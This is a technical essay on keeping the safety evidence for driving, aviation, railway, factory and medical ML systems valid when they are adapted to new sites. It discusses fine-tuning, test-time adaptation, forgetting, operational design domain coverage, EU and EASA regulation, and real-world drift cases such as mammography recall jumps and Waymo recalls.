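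Synthetic images can help adapt camera-based models to a new site. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested them in Boston. Its image generator receives the lanes and vehicle outlines of a real Singapore scene, along with a description of Boston's appearance that another model wrote from unlabelled Boston video, and redraws the scene in Boston's style. The lanes and vehicles stay in place, so the original labels still apply. *CityGen* pretrained each model on these images and then fine-tuned it on the real ones from Singapore.

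| Training data | Vehicle and pedestrian detection (higher is better) | Map segmentation (higher is better) | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 0.442% |
| Singapore, plus synthetic Boston-style images | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.350% |
| Singapore and Boston | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.373% |

The synthetic images closed almost half of the gap in detection but less than a quarter of the gap in segmentation, the task of marking road and lane areas. This is plausible because the generator changes how a street looks but not its layout, so the images still show only Singapore's roads, with traffic on the left. The model trained on both cities may also lead partly because it memorised Boston streets.

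Some of the gain did not depend on Boston's appearance. When Qian and colleagues described Singapore to the generator instead, detection still rose to 11.24, a gain more than a third the size of the full improvement. Variety alone helped, as it did when runway researchers mixed images from several simulators. There is no test in Singapore, the home site, to show whether the synthetic images improve or reduce performance there.

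### Fine-tuning on the new city

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model and continues training on labelled examples from the new site. The model already has general skills, so it should need less data than one trained from scratch. For a planner, the label is the path a human driver took.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested SparseDrive across the two nuScenes cities, Boston and Singapore. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, it planned paths that were on average 0.904 metres from the human driver's, and 0.174% of them led to a collision. Fine-tuning on the Singapore training data reduced these figures to 0.544 metres and 0.114%. In the opposite direction, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 1.014 to 0.671 metres and the collision rate from 0.241% to 0.122%.

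A small local sample did not reliably give the same benefit. With a random 5% of the Singapore data, the distance barely changed (0.891 metres) and the collision rate was 0.198%, slightly higher than before. In Boston, training on 5% of the data gave most of the improvement in distance but little of the improvement in collisions. These collision rates are too low to compare closely, because the whole nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames and a rate of 0.2% amounts to a dozen of them at most.

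The nuScenes training and validation drives share streets, so the Singapore scores after fine-tuning measure performance at a known site, and some of the improvement probably comes from memorising particular places. A developer who wants to drive everywhere in Singapore should fine-tune in some districts and test in others.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights while it is in use. Nobody labels the images a car sees in service, so the method needs a training signal that does not depend on labels. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine two such signals. One is the uncertainty in the model's detections, which the method tries to reduce. The other is the difference between the car's current position and the position the model's previous plan set for this moment.

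After each frame, the method proposes a small change to the weights. It keeps the change only if the previous plan, recalculated with the new weights, comes closer to the car's actual position. In SparseDrive, it can change 7,680 of the 86 million weights, and each adjustment takes about 18 milliseconds.

The researchers trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and tested it in three districts of Singapore.

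| Test location | Distance from human path, before → after adaptation | Collision rate, before → after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m, not adapted | 0.01%, not adapted |
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51% → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45% → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10% → 0.06% |

Adaptation helped in every district, removing nearly half of the collisions in One-North but hardly any in Holland Village. Even after adaptation, the distances were about one and a half to two times the Boston figure. Fine-tuning with labels reduced the distance by 40% in the experiment by Yasarla and colleagues, compared with 5% to 15% here, although the two studies trained and tested SparseDrive differently.

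Fang and colleagues measure success by how much of the gap to the Boston score the method recovers. This assumes the whole gap comes from unfamiliarity, but One-North may be harder to drive in. Training SparseDrive in Singapore and testing it on the same frames would show how low the collision rate could go there.

The tests also used recordings of human driving, in which the car's position shows what a good driver did. In service, the model drives and the car goes roughly where the model planned, so the position signal is less informative. If the model plans to enter the wrong lane and does so, its prediction matches the car's position, and the method has no error to correct.

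Some closed-loop tests, in which the model drives, gave better results than this argument suggests. On ten simulated routes with heavy image noise, adaptation raised the driving score of all five models tested. But where the researchers had tried several settings for a model, they reported only the highest score. One model's score rose from 40.56 to 45.28, yet it still collided on eight of the ten routes. None of these tests involved a change of city.

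### What happens back home

Fine-tuning on data from a new site changes weights that the model also uses at its old sites. The new data contain no examples from the old sites, so nothing in training counters a decline in performance there. Machine-learning researchers call this decline forgetting.

*Continual Learning for Class- and Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports results for two networks trained to label each part of a street image, first on BDD100K, a varied collection of American drives, and then on Cityscapes, which covers European cities in dry daytime weather. The table lists these results alongside those of the cross-city studies. A dash marks a missing figure.

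| Change | Measure | Home site | New site, before | New site, after | Home site, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation, Boston to One-North | Collision rate (lower is better) | 0.01% | 0.45% | 0.25% | – |
| Fine-tuning, Boston to Singapore | Collision rate (lower is better) | – | 0.174% | 0.114% | – |
| Synthetic images, Singapore to Boston | Detection (higher is better) | – | 10.18 | 13.06 | – |
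| Fine-tuning, BDD100K to Cityscapes, 39 million weights | Segmentation (higher is better) | 59.6 | – | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning, BDD100K to Cityscapes, 1.2 million weights | Segmentation (higher is better) | 53.9 | – | 68.7 | 31.1 |

The home scores in the last two rows come from networks trained on both collections at once. Compared with those scores, fine-tuning lowered the large network's home score by 6.6 points and the small network's by 22.8. A network with fewer weights has less capacity to learn new skills while keeping old ones, which matters for systems that must run on modest hardware in a vehicle or an aircraft. The small network scored higher on Cityscapes after fine-tuning than after joint training (68.7 against 64.3), so a developer who tested only at the new site would have chosen the version that performed worse at home. The collections also differ in weather and time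 of day, so the change of location may not account for the whole loss.

Forgetting can also occur at a single site. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an object detector on simulated night images lowered its score on daytime images by 7.47 points, to 28.76. An airline that fine-tuned its runway detector on night landings would need to retest it in daylight.

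The usual remedies for forgetting are to freeze most of the weights or to keep training on some of the old data. A method that trains small added modules kept 76.0% of a driving model's earlier knowledge, according to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026). In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies by fine-tuning two planners on seven groups of nuPlan scenarios, one after another. The groups are types of situation, not cities, and the planners receive object positions instead of images. After each update, the researchers tested the planner in closed-loop simulation.

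Fine-tuning all the weights reduced Diffusion Planner's driving score from 0.823 to 0.538 and the weaker planner's from 0.528 to 0.258. The weaker planner passed 32 of 56 test scenarios before fine-tuning. Afterwards it failed 19 of those 32 and passed 4 that it had failed before.

Diffusion Planner's score fell to 0.318 even when the researchers froze its weights and trained only small added modules. When they also replayed 512 stored examples from each earlier group during training, it scored 0.828, about the same as before the updates. Without replay, training the modules on the groups in reverse order gave a final score of 0.776.

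Not all of this loss is forgetting. On average, the weaker planner already drove worse than the original version on each group immediately after training on that group. A standard measure of forgetting detected no change because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group. Li and colleagues therefore compare every update with the version in service.

They also found that tests on recorded drives can be misleading about whether an update improves driving. With the weaker planner, the update made predictions of human paths more accurate in 6 of 12 runs but lowered the closed-loop score in all 12. The gains from fine-tuning and test-time adaptation in Singapore were also measured by path errors and collision rates on recorded drives, so they may not mean that the car would drive better there.

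### Adaptation and the evidence gathered before release

Tests before release apply only to the weights tested. If the developer fine-tunes the model for a new city, the earlier results no longer describe the system, even at sites that have not changed. The developer can at least repeat the tests before releasing the update. Fine-tuning the twelve-airport landing system for a thirteenth airport would mean testing it again at the other twelve.

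Li and colleagues propose that developers count the scenarios that the version in service passes and the update fails. This count shows each new failure, which an average score can hide, but it requires many scenarios. With replay, the weaker planner's score on their 56 scenarios fell by 0.074, but the margin of error ranged from a loss of 0.182 to a gain of 0.036, so a test of that size cannot show whether the update is safe to release.

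Test-time adaptation leaves no opportunity to repeat the tests, because the weights change from frame to frame. Two cars that started with the same software would have different weights after driving down different streets, and nobody would have tested either set.

Fang and colleagues limit this problem by restoring the released weights at the start of each nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds. The adapted weights then depend only on the released ones and the current scene, so a developer can test the model and its adjustment procedure together on complete scenes, as one would test a filter that smooths successive measurements. Adaptation did no overall harm on unaltered nuScenes images, where it reduced the distance from the human path by 1.9% and collisions by 3.4% on average over five models. However, resetting the weights also discards whatever the model has learned about Singapore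 in the previous scene.

Without resets, the safeguards are weaker. The method keeps each adjusted weight within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, but the average also moves, so over a long drive the weights could drift far from the released ones. The check that accepts or rejects a change considers only the car's position, not its safety, and it needs accurate positioning. When the researchers added typical errors of 2 metres in position and 5 degrees in heading, along with motion blur, the improvement in path accuracy almost disappeared. This would be a serious limitation for a landing aid meant to work when satellite navigation fails.

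Adaptation can also make a runtime monitor miss errors, because part of the method makes detections more confident whether or not they are correct. If a monitor raises an alarm when confidence drops below a level set before release, adaptation at an unfamiliar site could push confidence back above that level while the detections were still wrong. The developer could run an unadjusted copy of the released model beside the adapted one, and base the alarm on the copy's confidence and on any large disagreement between the two. This would roughly double the computing needed, but the alarm would then rely on weights that had been tested.

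## Arguing that the data cover the operating environment

A test result applies only to conditions that the test data include. Before releasing a system, a developer therefore has to argue that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). The developer can list the sites where the system will work and collect data at each, or describe the environment by parameters, such as light, weather, angle of descent and runway surface, and collect data for combinations of their values.

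Defining an operating environment by parameters works best where people control that environment. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, cites an example from weld inspection. Experts defined a defect detector's operational design domain (ODD) by image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of the workpiece by up to 5 millimetres. Little else changes under a fixed camera on a production line, but a runway seen from a descending aircraft varies in many more ways.

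### Counting combinations

Suppose the engineers of the twelve-airport landing system choose six parameters: light, weather, the airport's published angle of descent, runway surface, marking style and surroundings. They divide each into four levels, such as day, low sun, dusk and night for light. That gives 24 levels in total and 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations.

Few projects could film all 4,096 combinations, so the engineers might cover only pairs of levels. Six parameters with four levels each form 15 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 in total. One image contains 15 of these, and about 20 well-chosen images contain them all. This approach relies on every failure having at most two causes. If a detector misses runways only when they are pale and wet and the sun is low, the failure has three causes. There are 1,280 combinations of three levels,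 and 20 images contain at most 400 of them, so the images may not include the one that causes the failure.

Engineers can choose images this freely only in a simulator. At a real airport the angle of descent, surface, markings and surroundings are fixed, and only light and weather change between visits, so each airport supplies one of the 256 possible combinations of the four fixed features. The table shows what twelve airports can cover if engineers film each in all 16 combinations of light and weather. "Varied" airports differ from one another as much as possible. The last column assumes that the airports fall into four types, with the same four fixed features within each type.

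| Combinations of | Total | Covered by twelve varied airports | Covered by twelve airports of four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 24 | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
| Two levels | 240 | 216 (90%) | 168 (70%) |
| Three levels | 1,280 | 880 (69%) | 464 (36%) |
| All six | 4,096 | 192 (5%) | 64 (2%) |

A checklist that checks the levels of each factor separately would show full coverage even when every steep approach in the data leads to a runway with the same surface. Nobody would then know how the detector handles a steep approach to a different surface.

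The airline does not need the missing combinations, because its flights can encounter only 192 combinations of airport, light and weather, and the data include all of them. The images therefore cover the whole operating environment of a system used only at these airports, but at most 5% of the environment of a system meant for airports in general.

One image per combination shows only that the engineers did not overlook that combination. By the formula for failure-free trials, bounding the failure rate at 5% takes 59 independent approaches without a failure. This would require 11,328 approaches to cover each of the airline's 192 combinations, and about 242,000 to cover all 4,096. Covering every pair of levels would require only 944, because each approach counts towards 15 pairs.

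A coverage ratio is the share of combinations for which the data contain enough examples. It depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the parameters. If they merge each parameter's four levels into two, 64 combinations remain, and the twelve airports could cover up to 48 of them. The ratio could then rise from 5% to as much as 75% with no new images. A developer who quotes a ratio should also state the parameters, their levels, and whether the count is of single levels, pairs or full combinations.

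### Conditions that nobody listed

Listing sites has the advantage that filming at an airport captures its hangars, lake and worn paint even if nobody named them. The method still misses unnamed conditions that change between visits. If the engineers film all twelve airports in summer with a clean lens, their data contain no snowbanks or lens dirt, even if the list of airports is complete. A parametric description can miss both the fixed features and the changing conditions if nobody names them.

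*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, sorts the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD) into environmental ones, such as temperature, operational ones, such as speed and pitch, and those that describe system health, such as a failed sensor. The paper grew out of the aviation industry's work on a standard for machine learning. It calls ordinary data inside the ODD "nominal" and data outside it "outliers". "Novelty" data lie within every stated limit but belong outside the ODD, because its description lacks a parameter that matters.

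Their example is a model that assists during take-off and receives only altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The engineers left out air temperature, which affects the speed of sound. In warmer air than the training data came from, the model responds to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as it should respond to Mach 0.225. Both inputs are within range, so a range check does not detect the problem. Kaakai and colleagues note that novelty data may be undetectable in use, since engineers who could detect them would already have listed the missing parameter. The main defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly during development. A check for implausible outputs catches some of the errors caused by parameters that were missed.

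A misplaced limit does less harm than a missing parameter. In the same example, the ODD ends at Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed at take-off. A monitor can detect when they do, because it already measures speed.

The distinction between novelty data and outliers is a good reason to name the sites in the ODD. If the landing system's ODD consists only of the six parameters, a thirteenth airport with ordinary values for them is inside the ODD, and images from that airport are novelty data. If the ODD names the twelve airports, the same images are outliers, and a coarse position check can reject them. Naming the airports doesn't help with a new hangar or a repainted threshold at one of the twelve, because that airport is still in the ODD.

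Kaakai and colleagues also separate the ODD of a component from that of the model inside it. In their example, engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the component has to handle lower altitudes by other means. Similarly, a landing system could offer guidance only in daylight at an airport with few night recordings.

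Some combinations cannot occur, and engineers may leave them out of the count. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off roll at 15,000 feet, because no runway lies that high. Snow at a Florida airport would be another for practical purposes. Each omission raises the coverage ratio, so each needs a reason that an assessor can check. In 2023, aviation had no standard process for verifying ODD coverage, and Kaakai and colleagues planned to write one.

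### From flight limits to image requirements

The operational design domain (ODD) of a landing system describes where the aircraft may be, but the system's neural network takes images as input. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi and colleagues translate limits on the flight into properties of the images, then turn those properties into requirements that engineers can check against a dataset. Their example is *LARD*, a dataset of runway images.

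The width of a runway in the image shows why the translation matters. The approach cone in *LARD 2.0* extends from 6,000 metres out to 280 metres out. By the relation that Daedalean's system uses to find its distance, a camera with a constant f of 4,000 pixels shows a runway 45 metres wide as 30 pixels wide at the far end of the cone and 643 pixels wide at the near end. The data must then cover widths from 30 to 643 pixels, or from about 15 pixels if the ODD also admits runways as narrow as 23 metres.

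Images taken at evenly spaced distances do not evenly cover the range of runway widths in pixels. The runway is wider than 321 pixels, half the maximum, only in the last 280 metres of the cone, which would supply 5% of the images. A dataset can therefore look balanced by distance but contain few images like those the network receives just before landing.

Checking that images lie inside the ODD also does not show that they cover it. Dario and colleagues found 64% of *LARD* images inside their ODD, a figure that measures how much of the data was relevant. A thousand images taken from one position on one sunny day could all lie inside the ODD and leave nearly all of it uncovered.

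### European aviation guidance

EASA's concept paper lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges for machine learning. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD, and representative if their mix matches the mix in service. One dataset rarely does both well. Suppose one of the twelve airports receives 1% of the airline's landings. A representative test set of 2,000 approaches would include 20 there, and even if the system handled all 20 correctly, its failure rate at that airport could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 flawless approaches there, and therefore a representative test set of 5,900.

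A complete set needs only 59 approaches at each of the 12 airports, or 708 in total. The unweighted average of the results no longer estimates how often the system fails across the airline's network, but the engineers can correct this by weighting each airport's result by its share of landings. The airline knows these shares from its schedule. If the operating environment is defined by parameters instead of a list of sites, the engineers must know how often each combination of weather, light and surface occurs, which is much harder to find out.

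The concept paper describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants whose systems assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the paper's contents as usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

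In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and will prevent adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems. The first limit would probably exclude, for now, a system like the runway aligner of Paul and colleagues, whose failure could be catastrophic. The second would exclude a landing system that adjusts its weights in flight, so the coverage argument would not have to allow for test-time adaptation.

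### A driverless regional train

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The German project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train, which has to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains how the argument uses evidence about data.

The team began with 22 known weaknesses of AI systems, among them an inadequate ODD, insufficient data representation and inaccurate labels. For each weakness they set goals specific to the train, turned the goals into verifiable requirements, and chose methods to produce the evidence. For the train, "lack of robustness" partly concerns fog and heavy rain, which would hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies these steps to the network that marks the rails in the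 camera image.

The hard step is setting the requirement, which usually needs a threshold. It may be impossible to determine how, for example, mislabelled images affect the safety of the whole train, so Zeller and Schnitzer rely on the judgement of railway, safety and AI experts. The argument can also be long even when the ODD is small. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a pedestrian detector whose safety case was huge and not clearly complete, despite a very restricted ODD.

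Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, gives the target for the whole detection function as a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss one in a hundred of the people and obstacles it should detect. The project derived this from the principle that the train should be as safe overall as one with a driver. It counts failures per obstacle instead of per hour because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. By the formula for flawless trials, showing that the system meets this target with 95% confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a miss.

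The engineers measure the rate on a set of scenarios, so the choice of scenarios can decide the result. For example, a detector might miss 0.5% of people who are standing and 20% of people who are lying down. If 20 of 1,000 scenarios contain a person lying down and the rest contain a person standing, it misses 0.9% overall and passes. If 100 contain a person lying down, it misses 2.5% and fails. The developer therefore needs evidence of how often each situation occurs on real tracks, and a separate limit on the rate in dangerous situations. Zeller's account gives the target but no measured rate.

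Zeller and Schnitzer name four weaknesses that the project could not show it had dealt with. The first is the gap between synthetic and real images. The team also could not show that the detector is reliable in the corner cases of the ODD, which would require a way to find those cases and a monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes. They did not address the network's uncertainty and had not tried the available methods for detecting drift in the data on the train.

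The first two gaps make each other worse. Nobody can stage every rare combination of weather, obstacle and posture on a real line, so synthetic images are the obvious way to fill those parts of the ODD. But without evidence that synthetic images can stand in for real ones, they are weak evidence of coverage. Zeller and Schnitzer consider insufficient data representation a weakness that existing methods can handle, but that is convincing only for common conditions.

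The project also examined whether the network had learned what its data covered, a useful complement to counting images because a network can ignore a condition that its dataset includes. Zeller describes a test of whether a human concept, such as a vehicle on the rails, influences the network's output. If a concept is missing, engineers can retrain the network on images that contain it. The network had learned the concepts of a person and a vehicle on the rails, but the two received identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the network responds to something in their common context. If that context is the track around them, a person on an unfamiliar kind of track might be harder to detect.

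PROWL, a monitor for unlisted objects, stores typical features of every object in the ODD and flags parts of the image that match none of them, including a shopping trolley on the track. Kaakai and colleagues' pessimism about novelty data therefore applies less to PROWL, but only for things that occupy part of the image. A missing parameter such as haze affects the whole image and need not look like an object.

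For a train, engineers could also combine the two methods. A train cannot leave its line, so they could film the entire line in every season and treat it as a list of known sites. That would cover the rails, signals and platforms, but people and fallen trees can appear anywhere on the line, and for them the engineers would still need parameters such as posture, clothing and distance. They would also have to maintain the argument while the system is in service. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) contrasts traditional railway software, which engineers test and validate during design, with machine learning, for which the project aims to establish a continuing cycle of development and safety assessment.

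### People in a factory hall

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a factory system that must stop a robot arm when a person comes near but let it continue when an automated vehicle does. The researchers built the system's ODD largely from existing industrial standards. They took climatic conditions from standards for industrial equipment, and body sizes and speeds from standards on human measurements and collaborative robots. The ODD sets human walking speed at 1.6 metres a second, for example. None of these standards deals with machine learning. They are useful because the people who set the parameters know factories and had no dataset to justify.

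The team then filmed a robot arm and people in a laboratory with three ceiling cameras. They looked for scenes in which common detectors failed, and collected more data when a situation was rare in the dataset or a new difficulty appeared. They treat the ODD as open to revision, so if a detector is found to be sensitive to an unlisted factor, that factor becomes a parameter. This is a practical response to novelty data, but it works only for factors that cause a failure someone observes.

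The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in 2,520 test frames, or about 25%. The test set deliberately includes hard cases, such as fully covered people, so the rate in a real factory may be lower. The requirement is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining nine consecutive frames, because the chance of missing a person in all nine would be 0.25⁹, or about four in a million.

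The paper states that the errors in the nine frames must be independent, but its own examples suggest that they are not. The detector struggled with a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person hidden behind a box, and both look much the same a fraction of a second later. If one visit in a thousand involves a pose that the detector misses in every frame, the system misses at least one visit in a thousand, however many frames it combines.

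The units also do not match, because four in a million is the chance of failure for one group of nine frames, while the limit is per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If a person is in view throughout and errors are independent, the system would miss a whole group about 0.016 times an hour, which is about 1,600 times the limit. A missed group leads to harm only if the arm then hits the person, so the true risk is lower, but the paper's calculation does not show that it is low enough.

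Kurzidem and colleagues add two safeguards that rely less on the data. The other cameras may see a person from a better angle, and a conventional algorithm detects motion. Both could miss a worker who crouches behind a crate and keeps still. The laboratory is also a single site, so a factory that installed the system would have to add images of its own hall, machines and work clothes.

### What the EU AI Act presumes

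European law gives data from the place of use a formal advantage. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act governs the data used to develop systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

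Under Article 42(1) of the AI Act, systems "trained and tested on data reflecting the specific geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting" of use are presumed to comply with Article 10(4) (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 42*). A scan-reading system trained and tested on data from one hospital's patients, for use in that hospital, would seem to qualify.

The presumption covers only that paragraph. The manufacturer still has to show that the data are representative and complete enough for Article 10(3), and that the system meets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Two other paragraphs of Article 42 offer a presumption under Article 15, but only for cybersecurity.

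The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows why the limit is sensible. Their pooled network was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. For use at those sites, the data reflected the setting about as well as data can, so the network would probably earn the presumption. Yet networks trained on such pooled X-rays learned to use the hospital of origin as a clue to the diagnosis.

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 42, do not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. Annex I lists the product laws concerned in two sections. Section A includes toys and recreational craft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*) as well as medical devices, and the full set of high-risk rules applies to these products. Section B contains aviation, road vehicles and railways, to which only a few articles apply under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*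 (2026), the "omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026. Lawmakers who write aviation rules must instead take into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Articles 10 and 15.

Article 42 is in Section 5 of that chapter, so EASA's rules need not include its presumption, which makes it easier to meet the duty to use data suited to the setting. The rules must still take account of the duty itself, and the developer of the twelve-airport system cannot assume that images from the twelve airports are enough to meet it.

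The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Before the change, the maker of a robot with a high-risk person detector could have expected to qualify for the presumption by training and testing the detector on data from the customer's factory. The Commission must now add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Section 2 and four other articles, which do not include Article 42.

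Medical devices stay in Section A, but the Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 10, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The high-risk rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

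Products already on sale by then get a further exemption. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a scan reader before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if exempt until then. The recital that explains the exemption does not mention fine-tuning. If regulators treat fine-tuning for a new hospital as a significant change, the adapted reader will have to meet Article 10, but the manufacturer can still sell the unadapted version to the same hospital without meeting it.

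## Known sites that change, and systems moved to new ones

Evidence gathered before release describes the operating environment as it was when the engineers collected their data. The site can later change, or an operator can move the system to a site that the data does not cover.

### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

Between 2016 and 2019 the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines, on different dates. Researchers later ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 examinations from those years to see which women it would have recalled for further tests. Its monthly recall rate jumped with each machine's upgrade, from 8–13% to 24–39%, although the AI had not changed. The human readers' rate stayed between about 3% and 8%. A change in the patients is unlikely to explain the jumps, because they followed upgrades made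 at different times.

The new software evidently changed the images in a way that raised the AI's scores. The researchers therefore needed separate thresholds of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new, on a scale from 0 to 1. With these thresholds, the AI recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers that the service had detected. With the supplier's standard threshold, it would have recalled almost half of the women.

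Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). They chose a threshold for each of two screening services using that service's own scans from around 2016. In late 2023 they ran the system at both services without letting its results affect patients. After about two weeks it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

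The system separated women with cancer from women without it equally well in both periods, with an AUC of 0.98. A higher threshold lowered the recall rate at the first service to 6.7%, two points above the human reader, which was the largest gap the researchers had planned to allow. The second service stayed at 10.0%, more than five points above the human reader. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes, including newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of patients. The machines probably mattered, because among the older scans the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

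Neither working term fits these cases neatly. The models could still rank patients after the change, as benign specialisation requires, but a threshold set on old scans no longer worked. The fault is easy to notice because a service can count recalls without waiting for diagnoses. If the recall rate jumps from 11% to 30%, about 15 of the first 50 women screened after an upgrade will be recalled instead of five or six, far more than chance would explain.

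A rise in missed cancers takes much longer to show up. The London services examined 3,678 women before the researchers reset the thresholds. At the study's average rate, about 29 of them had a cancer that screening would find. A system that missed one in five of these instead of one in ten would have missed about three more, which is too few to notice.

### Road works on familiar freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its product chief told Fast Company (2025) that freeway driving should spread to new markets faster than driving on ordinary streets, because freeways look "much more similar across states".

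Within six months, Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones in two of those first three areas, as Waymo reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active works. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

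Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no injuries or collisions. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance and give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters them.

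The similarity between freeways didn't help when workers closed a lane on one the cars already used, though the product chief may well be right that freeways resemble one another from state to state. The first fix did not prevent the second failure. The 13 cars that made errors did so on only three days, so they provide far fewer than 13 independent observations. Waymo does not report whether the cars' stored maps contributed.

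A flood in the same month exposed a different weakness. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Perception had worked, so a monitor that checks only perception would have found no error.

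On the day of the flood, Waymo limited the conditions in which all 3,791 vehicles in the recall could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. It could do this in hours because it owns every car. A manufacturer that has sold its system to hundreds of hospitals or airlines would have to persuade each of them to act.

Neither recall report attributes the defect to an unfamiliar city. An earlier recall also resulted from a defect tied to a situation instead of a place. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before its lights stopped flashing.

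### How robotaxis enter a new city

Waymo introduces its cars to a new city in stages. Waymo (2023) described sending a small fleet that specialists first drove by hand. The cars then drove themselves while specialists reported problems to the engineers. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2025), the company still began with manual driving when it entered Baltimore in December 2025, and it was working with state officials to make driverless service legal.

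Waymo (2025) says it compares its cars' driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. Preparing for Denver took several months and included mapping the roads, training the system and hiring local teams, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Waymo also did training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare for snow (Quartz, 2026). It thus combined the two ways of covering an operational design domain (ODD) by collecting data on street layout in the city itself and data on winter driving elsewhere.

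Waymo's San Diego launch shows the later stages of moving to a new city. In July 2026 Waymo announced driverless operation there for employees only. By late August it had final approval to start service in the city (Aere, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, 2026). It began admitting the public gradually in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and on 14 October it opened the service to everyone in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). San Antonio had taken longer, as invited riders could use the service there from February (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026).

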